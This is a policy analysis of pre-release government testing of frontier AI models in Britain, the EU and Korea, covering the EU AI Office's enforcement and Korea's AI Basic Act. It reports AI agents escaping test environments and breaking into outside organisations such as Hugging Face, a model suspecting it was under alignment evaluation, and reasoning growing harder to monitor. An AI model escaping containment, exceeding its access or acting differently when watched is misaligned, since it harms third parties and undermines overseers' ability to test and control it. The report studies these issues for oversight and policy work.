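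This is a reasonable argument for delaying a wide release of a model that is good at finding security flaws. It is a weaker reason to keep the model from an allied government's testers, who would be few and whose country's systems are exposed to the same attacks. It also does little to justify withholding models already on sale, as the three September models were by the time of Politico's report.

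The July incident is another possible reason. Anthropic might have hesitated to give a stronger model to a laboratory where agents running on the previous one had just got out of control. The company certainly had such incidents in mind in the 5.1 system card, where it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. But this explanation is a guess, and if Anthropic did object, it did not do so for long.

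### October and November: British access returns

On 12 October the British government said that its institute would keep its pre-release access to models, after Washington withdrew the request. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan partly credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together.

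Britain had recovered its access through diplomacy and could lose it again. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). UK AISI had access before the launch, and the system card has a section on its testing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that section among those on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

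The institute tested a pre-release version, as its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) confirms. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so its results may mislead testers. A government needs to know about this problem before it relies on such tests, and the institute could not have measured it in a new model without early access.

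It is less clear how long the testers had with Mythos 5.2 or whether they could examine its internals. If they started only after the October announcement, they had four weeks at most. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes tracking since May how easily monitors can catch misbehaving models in the institute's "pre-deployment testing of frontier models". So the September dispute interrupted the institute's work on new models but did not end it.

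It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever gave KAISI or J-AISI a Mythos model, and if so on what terms. Any access was probably voluntary, since neither institute can itself fine a company for refusing. The comparison between testers with and without legal powers behind them therefore relies on the EU and Britain.

### Whether the EU's legal powers made the difference

The argument that the law secured access rests mostly on timing. Anthropic largely refused EU bodies access in April, the Commission's powers began on 2 August, and ENISA had Mythos 5 about a month later. The Commission had also said in advance that it would use its powers if necessary. A company that expects a legal demand may prefer to cooperate while it can still negotiate terms, and the size of the possible fines gives it good reason to do so. The threat of a demand can therefore work even if the Commission never issues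 a legal decision.

There is no sign that the Commission used its power to evaluate models under Article 92. ENISA is a separate agency from the AI Office, but the Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so ENISA's involvement doesn't rule out a formal evaluation. However, the dates make a formal evaluation of Anthropic's compliance with the Act unlikely. The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, so it would have had to receive an answer, judge it inadequate and adopt a decision in less than three weeks.

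A cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5, which looks much more like the result of a negotiation than of a systemic-risk investigation by the Office. An investigation could have let the Office move faster, but the Office would then have had more reason to demand the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

Anthropic also risked less by sharing Mythos 5 in September than by sharing Mythos Preview in April. Once a successor is out, the older model is worth less to competitors. Attackers would also gain less from stealing it, at least if other models with similar abilities are available by then. ENISA works on the security of European networks, so in return it could help get the flaws that a model finds repaired. OpenAI's offer to the Commission may have added some commercial pressure. Any of these reasons could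 have been enough for Anthropic to share the model, and none depends on the AI Act.

UK AISI's access is further evidence that testing bodies did not need legal powers to get the models. The institute apparently had three of the four Mythos models before release, and it could run at least some of its tests with safety filters off. Anthropic had reasons to cooperate without a law. Stan, citing Bloomberg, describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and a developer benefits when capable outsiders find problems before its customers do. EU bodies were due to gain legal powers but had no comparable record of testing Anthropic's models.

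The law may still have influenced when Anthropic agreed to share a model with ENISA, even if other considerations decided which model and on what terms. To find out, we would need to know what Anthropic and the Commission said to each other over the summer, and whether the AI Office ever received a Mythos model. If Anthropic began giving EU testers its newest models before release, as it does with British testers, that would be stronger evidence of the law's influence, although better relations could produce the same result.

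The episode shows that voluntary access can be early, deep and repeated, and that a tester can lose it through no fault of its own. It cannot show how often this will happen, because it mainly concerns one company over eight months, and much of what is known about the refusals comes from anonymous press sources.

The episode also gives little evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a binding demand. The White House's reported request was informal too, yet British ministers had to lobby to have it withdrawn. A company that received a formal demand from Brussels and a contrary request from Washington would have to weigh the risk of a fine against that of displeasing its own government. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic did not face that choice over a Mythos model in 2026.

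## The AI Office's first enforcement and the models that escaped testing

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office used only the mildest of them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and by October it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. As of early December, no Article 92 evaluation, corrective measure or fine is publicly known. The questions about the agents may lead to the first formal proceedings against a model provider, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

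### The requests of 24 August

Agence Europe and MLex both reported that more than 30 companies had received requests. MLex cites a Commission spokesman as saying that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. But the Office probably questioned far fewer than 30 companies about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow the EU's copyright rules. Questions about safety and security went to some developers of the "most advanced" models, whom Virkkunen did not name. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, likewise says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

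The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. The summary requirement is one of the easiest parts of the Act to enforce, because anyone can check whether a summary exists without testing a model. The first fine could be for breaching this requirement, although the escaped agents have attracted far more attention.

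The safety requests covered three subjects. The first was security, including how companies protect their computer systems and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor AI can steal a model. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Virkkunen later listed another security question, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The second was external testing, specifically how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The third was how companies monitor a model's use after release.

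The questions about external testing could be especially useful. UK AISI knows what access it receives but can only ask companies what they give to others. The Office can demand answers from several companies and compare what each considers "appropriate" access, a term the Code of Practice leaves undefined. However, the answers only describe access and do not let the Office test anything itself.

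Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. This spares cooperative companies some paperwork but leaves the Office with less reliable evidence about them. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a formal request, but Article 101 lists no fine for one given in an informal conversation.

Although the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", the companies had to answer them. Euractiv reports that if a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires the second request, so it seems to be a courtesy. In practice, it may let companies ignore the first request without being fined, though they have no legal right to do so.

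### Complaints and tips

When enforcement began, the Office opened a general complaint tool alongside its channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a general-purpose model. Anyone can use the tool to report the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

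None of the channels is designed for an organisation that an escaped agent has hacked. Such an organisation may have no inside knowledge of the developer and may not build on its models. It could try the general complaint tool by arguing that an agent is an AI system, or it could write to the Office. But the Act gives a specific right to complain about a model provider only to companies that build on the model.

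### The incidents and what the companies reported

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped testing and reached real organisations. OpenAI said in July that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's statement in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

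Not all of these incidents reached the Office through Article 55's duty to report serious incidents. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. The statement doesn't show whether Anthropic filed a formal Article 55 report or simply informed the Commission.

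The Commission also received a report about a later incident in which OpenAI agents took over a German website. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this in AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) and said the Commission had seen "many losses of control recently". It is unclear whether Google reported its Gemini incident under the Act.

In May, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report the incident, and Soares says the Act required a report.

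That may be hard to establish, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent enters a company's servers but does little damage, the incident might not meet the definition. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, which goes further. Soares notes that signatories commit to reporting cyber incidents. But the code is voluntary, so breaking it is not automatically a breach of the Act.

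Timing is also a problem. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic incidents. A fine for conduct that ended before the Commission had this power would invite a court challenge. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued into August, for example because a company still had not filed a report or fixed the way it contained its models.

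### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began by talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Foo reported the talks at the end of July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October.

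People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Speaking in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen mentioned only requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, and named neither company.

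The incidents were also on the agenda of the Office's 60-member scientific panel. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The panel is not publicly known to have sent the Office a formal alert.

Both companies have since replied to the requests. This is some evidence that a legal duty helps, because the Office had already tried voluntary disclosure and found it inadequate. How much it helps depends on whether the replies contained anything the companies had held back, which only they and the Commission know.

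### The case that the Act does not cover models in testing

The Commission takes a broad view of when the Act's safety duties apply. It told Soares that for each of the most advanced models, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

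Critics of this view start with Article 2, which sets the scope of the Act. It covers providers that place an AI system on the market or put one into service, including for their own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out the argument that a company using a model only in-house may have put something into service but has not placed the model on the market, so the rules for models do not apply.

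Two other passages support the critics. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 says providers' obligations should apply "once" their models are on the market.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) matters more here because the summer incidents happened during tests.

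Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation". Its basic concepts describe the moment when a product reaches a buyer or user, so they fit poorly when an unreleased product harms a third party.

### The case that duties begin before release

The best support for the Commission's view is the duty in Article 55 to assess the risks of a model's development, which a company cannot sensibly put off until development is over. The duty to notify the Commission about a very large model can also arise before release.

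The Code of Practice is more explicit. Its signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the law itself requires providers to evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market.

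But these arguments mostly concern models that will eventually be released. Pistillo warns that what a company must do while developing a covered model is a separate question from whether the Act covers a model at all. It is quite possible that a provider must test a future product from the start of pre-training but has no such duty for a model it never releases. On one reading, the Commission might even have to wait until a product launches to punish the provider for failing to test it earlier.

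Supporters of the European Commission's view argue that models kept in-house are covered by the part of recital 97 about models that a provider builds into its own AI system. Pistillo finds this argument the most persuasive. A model that does useful work inside a company usually needs tools, permissions and other software, and adding these turns it into an AI system. If the company then puts that system into service for its own use, the model counts as being on the market. The recital exempts purely internal uses, but in the Commission's reading this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it would not help the company with its most capable models.

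Pistillo also argues that the alternative would produce odd results, because the Act could apply to a fairly simple AI system that a company uses in-house but not to a much more capable general-purpose model used the same way. This is a fair criticism of the law, but it does not prove that the Act covers such models. The EU's legislators may have deliberately chosen lighter rules for models than for systems. They could also have written a clearer rule, as California did in Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

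### How far the research exemptions go

The exemption for scientific research covers a model or system only if a company built it specifically for that purpose and uses it for nothing else. A model used both for research and for writing ordinary product code would not qualify. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act treats differently and which could include much of the work at a company that sells AI models.

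The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo compares it with the EU's law on chemicals. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats work to develop or improve products separately. On this analogy, a company would find it harder to claim the exemption for a model that could easily escape its laboratory. The analogy is limited, because conditions can be controlled even if an experiment goes wrong. By contrast, under a recital in EU data protection law, scientific research should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work.

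The testing exemption in Article 2(8) is simpler and probably broader. Apollo Research, the testing firm that published Pistillo's analysis, reads it as covering the period before any deployment, whether internal or external. On that reading, it would protect a company that is still experimenting with a model, even if the Act would cover the model once staff started using it for their work.

Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions, but this may not cover an agent that leaves a test and enters a real company's systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules. This definition seems to require a planned trial, so a company that meant to keep its agent inside a simulation could say that it never carried out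 a real-world test. It would be strange if this left a careless company better off than one that had openly planned a trial.

### A model never meant for release

An internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited by Andrš (2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. By that argument, the Act could apply to OpenAI's model even if the company never intended to release it.

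The Commission's statement about a model's whole life does not settle whether the Act covers the research model, because a model comes within the Act when it is placed on the market, and this one never would be. The Commission's position would be stronger if the research model came from the same pre-training run as a product that OpenAI sells. It could then argue that the two are versions of one model, which OpenAI has already placed on the market.

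The argument from recital 97 depends on where and how OpenAI used the model. The Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union". If OpenAI ran the model only in the United States, for staff there, it did not obviously put anything into service in the EU. Another provision, which Pistillo discusses, covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU. This might be one reason for the Commission to ask whether any European organisations were affected. But that provision refers to systems rather than models, and a company whose servers are under attack is not using an AI's output in any ordinary sense.

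Even if OpenAI did use the model in Europe, the attack happened during a test, so the exemption for testing would apply unless the model was already in service. If OpenAI's staff were relying on the model for ordinary work at the time, the company could hardly claim that it was testing the model before putting it into service.

As written, the Act probably does not cover a research model that is still in testing and never leaves the United States. The Commission has a stronger case if it can connect the incident to a model on the European market, and the second of the two models in the Hugging Face attack may provide that connection. The Commission could also argue that the incident revealed weaknesses in how OpenAI assesses the risks of developing its commercial models. People who spoke to Bloomberg similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during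 internal research.

If the Commission loses this argument, the law will have a serious gap. Companies often have their most capable models in-house well before release. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before it was released to the public. During that time, an escaped agent can harm outsiders even if no one can buy the model. But a court could share this concern and still decide that legislators, not judges, must close the gap.

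The Commission would also need a suitable remedy. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this achieves little if the model is not for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggested that regulators spell out what precautions they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company fixes its safety problems. Such limits would be much more useful than a recall after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

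### Formal proceedings in preparation

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources said the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" from the two companies.

Formal proceedings can end in a fine, but opening them would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. The Commission would still have to set out preliminary findings and consider the companies' answers. The companies would have good reason to raise the argument about unreleased models at that point, and could take it to the Court of Justice if they lost.

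The Commission has made very little use of this part of the law so far. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the August requests "a necessary first step" but said they were not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

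The EU is still building some of that expertise. In July, Virkkunen announced a call to expand its capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, with the aim of having the added capacity running by 2027. The current shortage may partly explain why the Office has relied on documents, since a small team can send a company a letter, but testing an agent thoroughly requires specialists and secure computers.

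The Office also started cautiously because its policy is to try dialogue first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls dialogue a "first tool of choice". The October requests fit this policy, since the Office sent them after finding the companies' voluntary documents inadequate. Four months is too short to conclude that the Office is unwilling to go further.

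### Who decides what counts as safe

Some critics think the Office has a more basic problem than the choice of power. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office enforces the Act against definitions it has little control over. The Code of Practice tells companies which stages of their work to document, but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can therefore satisfy the code while disclosing little about the judgments behind its safety claims.

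One of her examples is OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task during a capability test, which left it unclear whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model, and disclosed that it had done so. But another company could count refusals as failures and report a much safer-looking score for a model with the same abilities. The Office would need to know how each company counted refusals before it could compare the two results.

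In another example, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying on its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The Office could use more testing to measure how often monitoring fails, but how much failure is acceptable is a judgment about risk, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments. Companies would have to explain each choice, but the Office would not tell them what to choose. This seems a useful and fairly modest reform, since it would make the companies' reports easier to compare. However, her criticism somewhat overstates the companies' legal protection. She says that signing the code creates a presumption of compliance, but the Digital Omnibus rules out such a presumption. The Commission can still find that a company's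 definition of acceptable risk breaches the Act.

The Commission does not seem to have answered this criticism directly, but it generally maintains that the existing law is adequate. When reporters asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission can also point to its powers to demand further information and run its own evaluations. If it used these powers, it could check a company's claims by its own methods, but it would still have to decide what level of risk is too high.

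Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories that develop the most advanced models. Staff on site could see decisions as a company made them, including the decision to stop testing, instead of reading about them in a report months later. They might also notice when a company gave an agent more internet access than a test required.

The proposal would probably need either new legislation or the companies' consent. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate particular models on specified grounds, but it is hard to read as allowing a permanent presence in a company's offices. Many of those offices are in the United States, where EU officials have no power to enter without permission. Consent may be easier to get than it once was, since Amodei has committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators. But a company can withdraw its consent, and evaluators who work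 beside its engineers every day may become reluctant to criticise them.

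## Korea's AI Basic Act and its safety institute

Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to manage their risks, but it gives the country's AI Safety Institute (KAISI) no power over those developers. The Ministry of Science and ICT receives their reports, investigates suspected breaches and can impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Until at least January 2027, the ministry generally intends to investigate and fine only in cases of serious harm.

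The Act both promotes and regulates AI. Parliament passed it on 26 December 2024, combining 19 bills into one, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The current table of contents, published in English by the state legal research institute KLRI (2026), lists 17 articles on developing the technology and its industry and ten on ethics and trustworthiness. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025), a study of the Act's limits in social security, describes it as a mixture of European rights protection and American industrial promotion, with rather more weight on promotion.

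The government promulgated the first amendment to the Act in January 2026. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) says that it gave a legal basis to a national AI research institute, separate from KAISI, and to wider use of AI in the public sector. Some provisions took effect on 22 January, together with the Act itself. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that others could not take effect until 21 July because they required changes to the Enforcement Decree, the government regulation that fills in the Act's details.

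### What Article 12 gives the institute

Under Article 12, the minister of science and ICT "may operate" a safety institute, so a minister who closed KAISI would not breach the article. The article does give the institute a name and a list of tasks in law, which would make it harder to close quietly. Summaries of the Act, including the one in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, often overstate the provision by saying that the Act establishes an institute.

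The institute's tasks are mostly research. It is to define and analyse AI safety risks, study policy, and develop evaluation methods, safety technology and standards. It also handles international cooperation and supports work under Article 32 to make the most powerful AI systems safe. None of these tasks lets KAISI require a company to hand over documents or a model.

KAISI could still influence how the ministry enforces the Act. Its researchers know more about testing models than most civil servants do, and the ministry could ask them to read a developer's risk assessment or examine evidence from an investigation. But if KAISI found the assessment not detailed enough, the ministry would be responsible for asking the company for more information. In the EU, the AI Office both judges the evidence and prepares the demand for more.

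### Duties for the most powerful systems

Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The company must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the minister. It does not have to let anyone else test the system, and it does not need the ministry's approval before release.

The Enforcement Decree limits these duties to AI that meets three conditions. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sets them out in its comments to the ministry:

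- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could do serious harm, on a wide scale, to people's lives, safety and basic rights.

Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Ten thousand chips could cross the EU threshold in under two weeks but would need nearly four months to cross the Korean one. Unlike the Commission, the ministry cannot designate models below the threshold. Article 32 applies only to systems that meet all three conditions, so it does not cover a dangerous model that took relatively little computation to train.

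When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, Korean officials said that no model in the world met the conditions. It is doubtful that no model met the computation condition, because outside estimates had put xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, well above 10^26 FLOP. The other two conditions require more judgment, and perhaps officials thought that no model yet posed a large enough risk. That view would be harder to defend for the models of late 2026, some of which can break into well-protected computer networks without human help.

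Article 32 also leaves the details of compliance to a ministerial notice, which was still a draft in August 2026. The draft would require a company to report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it. The company would then have seven days from that first report to describe the initial response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the harm and the plan to prevent a repeat.

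BSA considers these deadlines too short. Fifteen days may well be too little time to find out what went wrong with a large model, and a report that guesses at the cause will not be very useful. The objection to the 24-hour deadline is weaker. BSA contrasts it with the EU's 15 days, but that period applies to high-risk AI systems such as hiring software. For the most capable models, the EU Act requires reports "without undue delay", and under the Code of Practice a first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Korea's deadline would still be stricter, though a first report can be short.

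The draft also leaves unclear which incidents a company would have to report. It covers cases in which an AI malfunction or a similar cause creates a "risk", which it defines in terms of a person's life, body or fundamental rights. BSA points out that fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation. It proposes specific harms instead, such as death, serious physical injury or major property damage.

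This choice would matter in a case like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. An AI agent can break into a company's servers and read private data without injuring anyone or destroying anything. Under the draft, the intrusion could count as an infringement of privacy, and OpenAI would then have to report it if the system met the three conditions. Under BSA's narrower definition, OpenAI probably would not have to report it. BSA is right that a vague definition may overwhelm the ministry with reports of trivial errors, but a definition limited to severe harm would miss the break-ins that have most worried regulators elsewhere in 2026.

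BSA also worries about companies that adapt somebody else's model. Under the draft, a company that brings a system within Article 32 through a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties, including those for training stages it had no part in. It may not be able to see the original training data. This seems unfair, but it would rarely happen, because very few companies adapt models on the necessary scale. If the original developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the second company would have to add 2 × 10^25 to reach the threshold, which is twice the total that triggers the EU's heavier duties. The ministry could remove most of the remaining unfairness by adopting BSA's suggestion to limit the second company's duties to the risks that its own changes create.

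### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate when it discovers or suspects a breach, or when someone reports or complains about one. It can order the company to submit documents, and it can send officials to make inquiries. If necessary, the officials can enter the company's offices and inspect its records. The AI Office has no comparable power to enter the premises of a company it investigates only as the provider of a general-purpose model.

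If the investigation establishes a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores the order. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, describes this sequence for high-impact AI, which the Act defines as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring. The same sequence applies to Article 32, so a developer that never assesses the risks of its most powerful system can be fined only if the ministry finds out and orders an assessment, and the developer refuses.

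| Breach | When the ministry can fine the company |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | At once |
| Not appointing a representative in Korea when the Act requires one | At once |
| Not assessing or reducing risks under Article 32, or not submitting the results | After the company ignores an order |
| Not meeting the duties for high-impact AI | After the company ignores an order |

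In one respect this is backwards. The ministry can immediately fine a company for leaving a notice out of a chatbot, but it must issue an order before fining one that neglects the risks of an extremely capable model. There is some logic to this, since anyone can tell whether a notice is missing, while reasonable people may disagree about whether a risk assessment is good enough. With an order, the ministry tells the company exactly what it expects before imposing any penalty. But that doesn't justify giving the same warning to a company that submits no assessment at all.

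The Act is even weaker when a company refuses to cooperate with an investigation. Article 43, which sets out the fines, does not list failing to submit documents or refusing entry to officials. The ministry could try to treat the refusal as a breach and order the company to correct it, but the Act lets the minister issue orders based on an investigation's findings, and the refusal may have kept the ministry from finding anything.

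The maximum fine of 30 million won is too small to matter to a leading AI developer. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million, hundreds of times as much. A public order from the ministry might still embarrass a company or make it lose government contracts, which could matter more to Korean firms than to foreign ones.

For now, even these penalties are mostly on hold. In October 2025, CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, asked for a moratorium of at least six months and preferably a year, because the government did not expect to finish the Decree and some 400 pages of guidelines until weeks before the Act took effect. The following month, when the ministry announced the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, it promised a grace period of at least one year on fines.

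The US International Trade Administration reports that during the grace period the ministry will generally defer investigations as well as fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. Companies can meanwhile get advice from a help desk run by a software industry association.

Such a period is reasonable for small firms working out whether their hiring software counts as high-impact. It makes less sense for Article 32, which applies to a few very large developers with ample legal staff. The exceptions also fit Article 32 poorly, since its purpose is to prevent disasters. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but has not yet done so, would not obviously qualify as serious social harm.

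### Reaching developers outside Korea

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This matters for Article 32 because most companies that could plausibly reach the threshold are American or Chinese.

A foreign company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets any of several size tests in the Decree, such as worldwide revenue of one trillion won (somewhat under $700 million) or a daily average of one million Korean users. According to the International Trade Administration, the requirement may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order. The representative submits the company's Article 32 results to the ministry, and the law treats the representative's breaches of those duties as the company's own.

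The representative gives the ministry a local contact, even for developers that have customers in Korea but no other presence there. But appointing one costs a company little and does not give the ministry access to engineers, source code or servers in California. Officials can enter an office in Seoul, but they may find only sales staff. The fine is too small to matter, but a foreign developer that wants to keep its Korean customers will probably still cooperate to some extent to protect that business and its relations with the government.

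### Forty-two evaluations, none before release

By early August 2026 KAISI had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release, according to ministry figures reported in Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). Some of the evaluations covered the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The newspaper adds that Korea has no legal or institutional channel for the government to receive a model before release.

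That is true of the Act, but it does not fully explain why KAISI has had no early access. Britain has no such law either, and UK AISI has tested several leading models before release. Article 12 allows KAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers, but it probably has less to offer them in return. UK AISI is larger and has a long record of difficult tests, so developers learn something from working with it. American companies have reasons to work with the American center because it belongs to their own government.

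Some of the 42 models are open-weight, so KAISI can test them in depth after release. It can download them, study their internals and retrain them without asking anyone, which is deeper access than most developers grant to outside testers. But if KAISI finds something alarming, the developer cannot take the weights back. The developer of a closed model can still fix a problem after release, but without the developer's help KAISI has only a customer's access.

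Money Today reported that Korea had published evaluation results for only one model, Kanana, from the Korean internet company Kakao. The ministry, KAISI and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards and testing body, jointly evaluated the model, according to Edaily. They tested Kanana Essence 1.5, which can handle images or sound as well as text, with tools developed in Korea. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the model scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3.

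This result is weak evidence about the most dangerous kinds of AI. The models are small, and the two foreign ones were well over a year old when the ministry announced the results in December 2025. Such safety benchmarks usually measure how often a model gives harmful or biased answers. A small model can score well by refusing to answer, and it may not know enough to be dangerous. Still, the exercise gave the Korean testers practice, and a published comparison puts some pressure on other developers to do better.

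One of the Korean benchmarks is AssurAI, which TTA, the university KAIST and Kakao built in a ministry project. It tests for risks relevant to Korean society and culture, which a translated English benchmark might miss. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* reports that Kakao used AssurAI to compare its newer Kanana-2 models with foreign models of similar size, and that Kakao's came first. A company that helped build a benchmark has an obvious advantage on it, even if it never trains on the questions. KAISI would be a more credible tester, particularly if it kept some of its questions secret.

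The ministry told Money Today that Korea leads in publishing government evaluations of commercial models. It said Britain had done only two such projects, both with the United States, and Japan, the EU and several other countries had done none. This considerably understates Britain's work, since UK AISI had published its own results on Claude Mythos Preview months earlier. Its measurements of simulated attacks are more useful to network defenders than a score showing that one small model is safer than another.

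KAISI seems to want to publish more. In June, 이 reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) that the institute would gradually release results it had kept private since it opened in November 2024, including results for open-source models. Even a short public record of the method and main findings for each of the 42 models would let outsiders judge how demanding the tests are.

### Shared tests and advice

KAISI has also tested models jointly with institutes abroad. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Japan, institutes from several countries gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, harmful requests in ten languages, including Korean. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and people had to check the automatic grading because it made mistakes. A later joint exercise tested AI agents.

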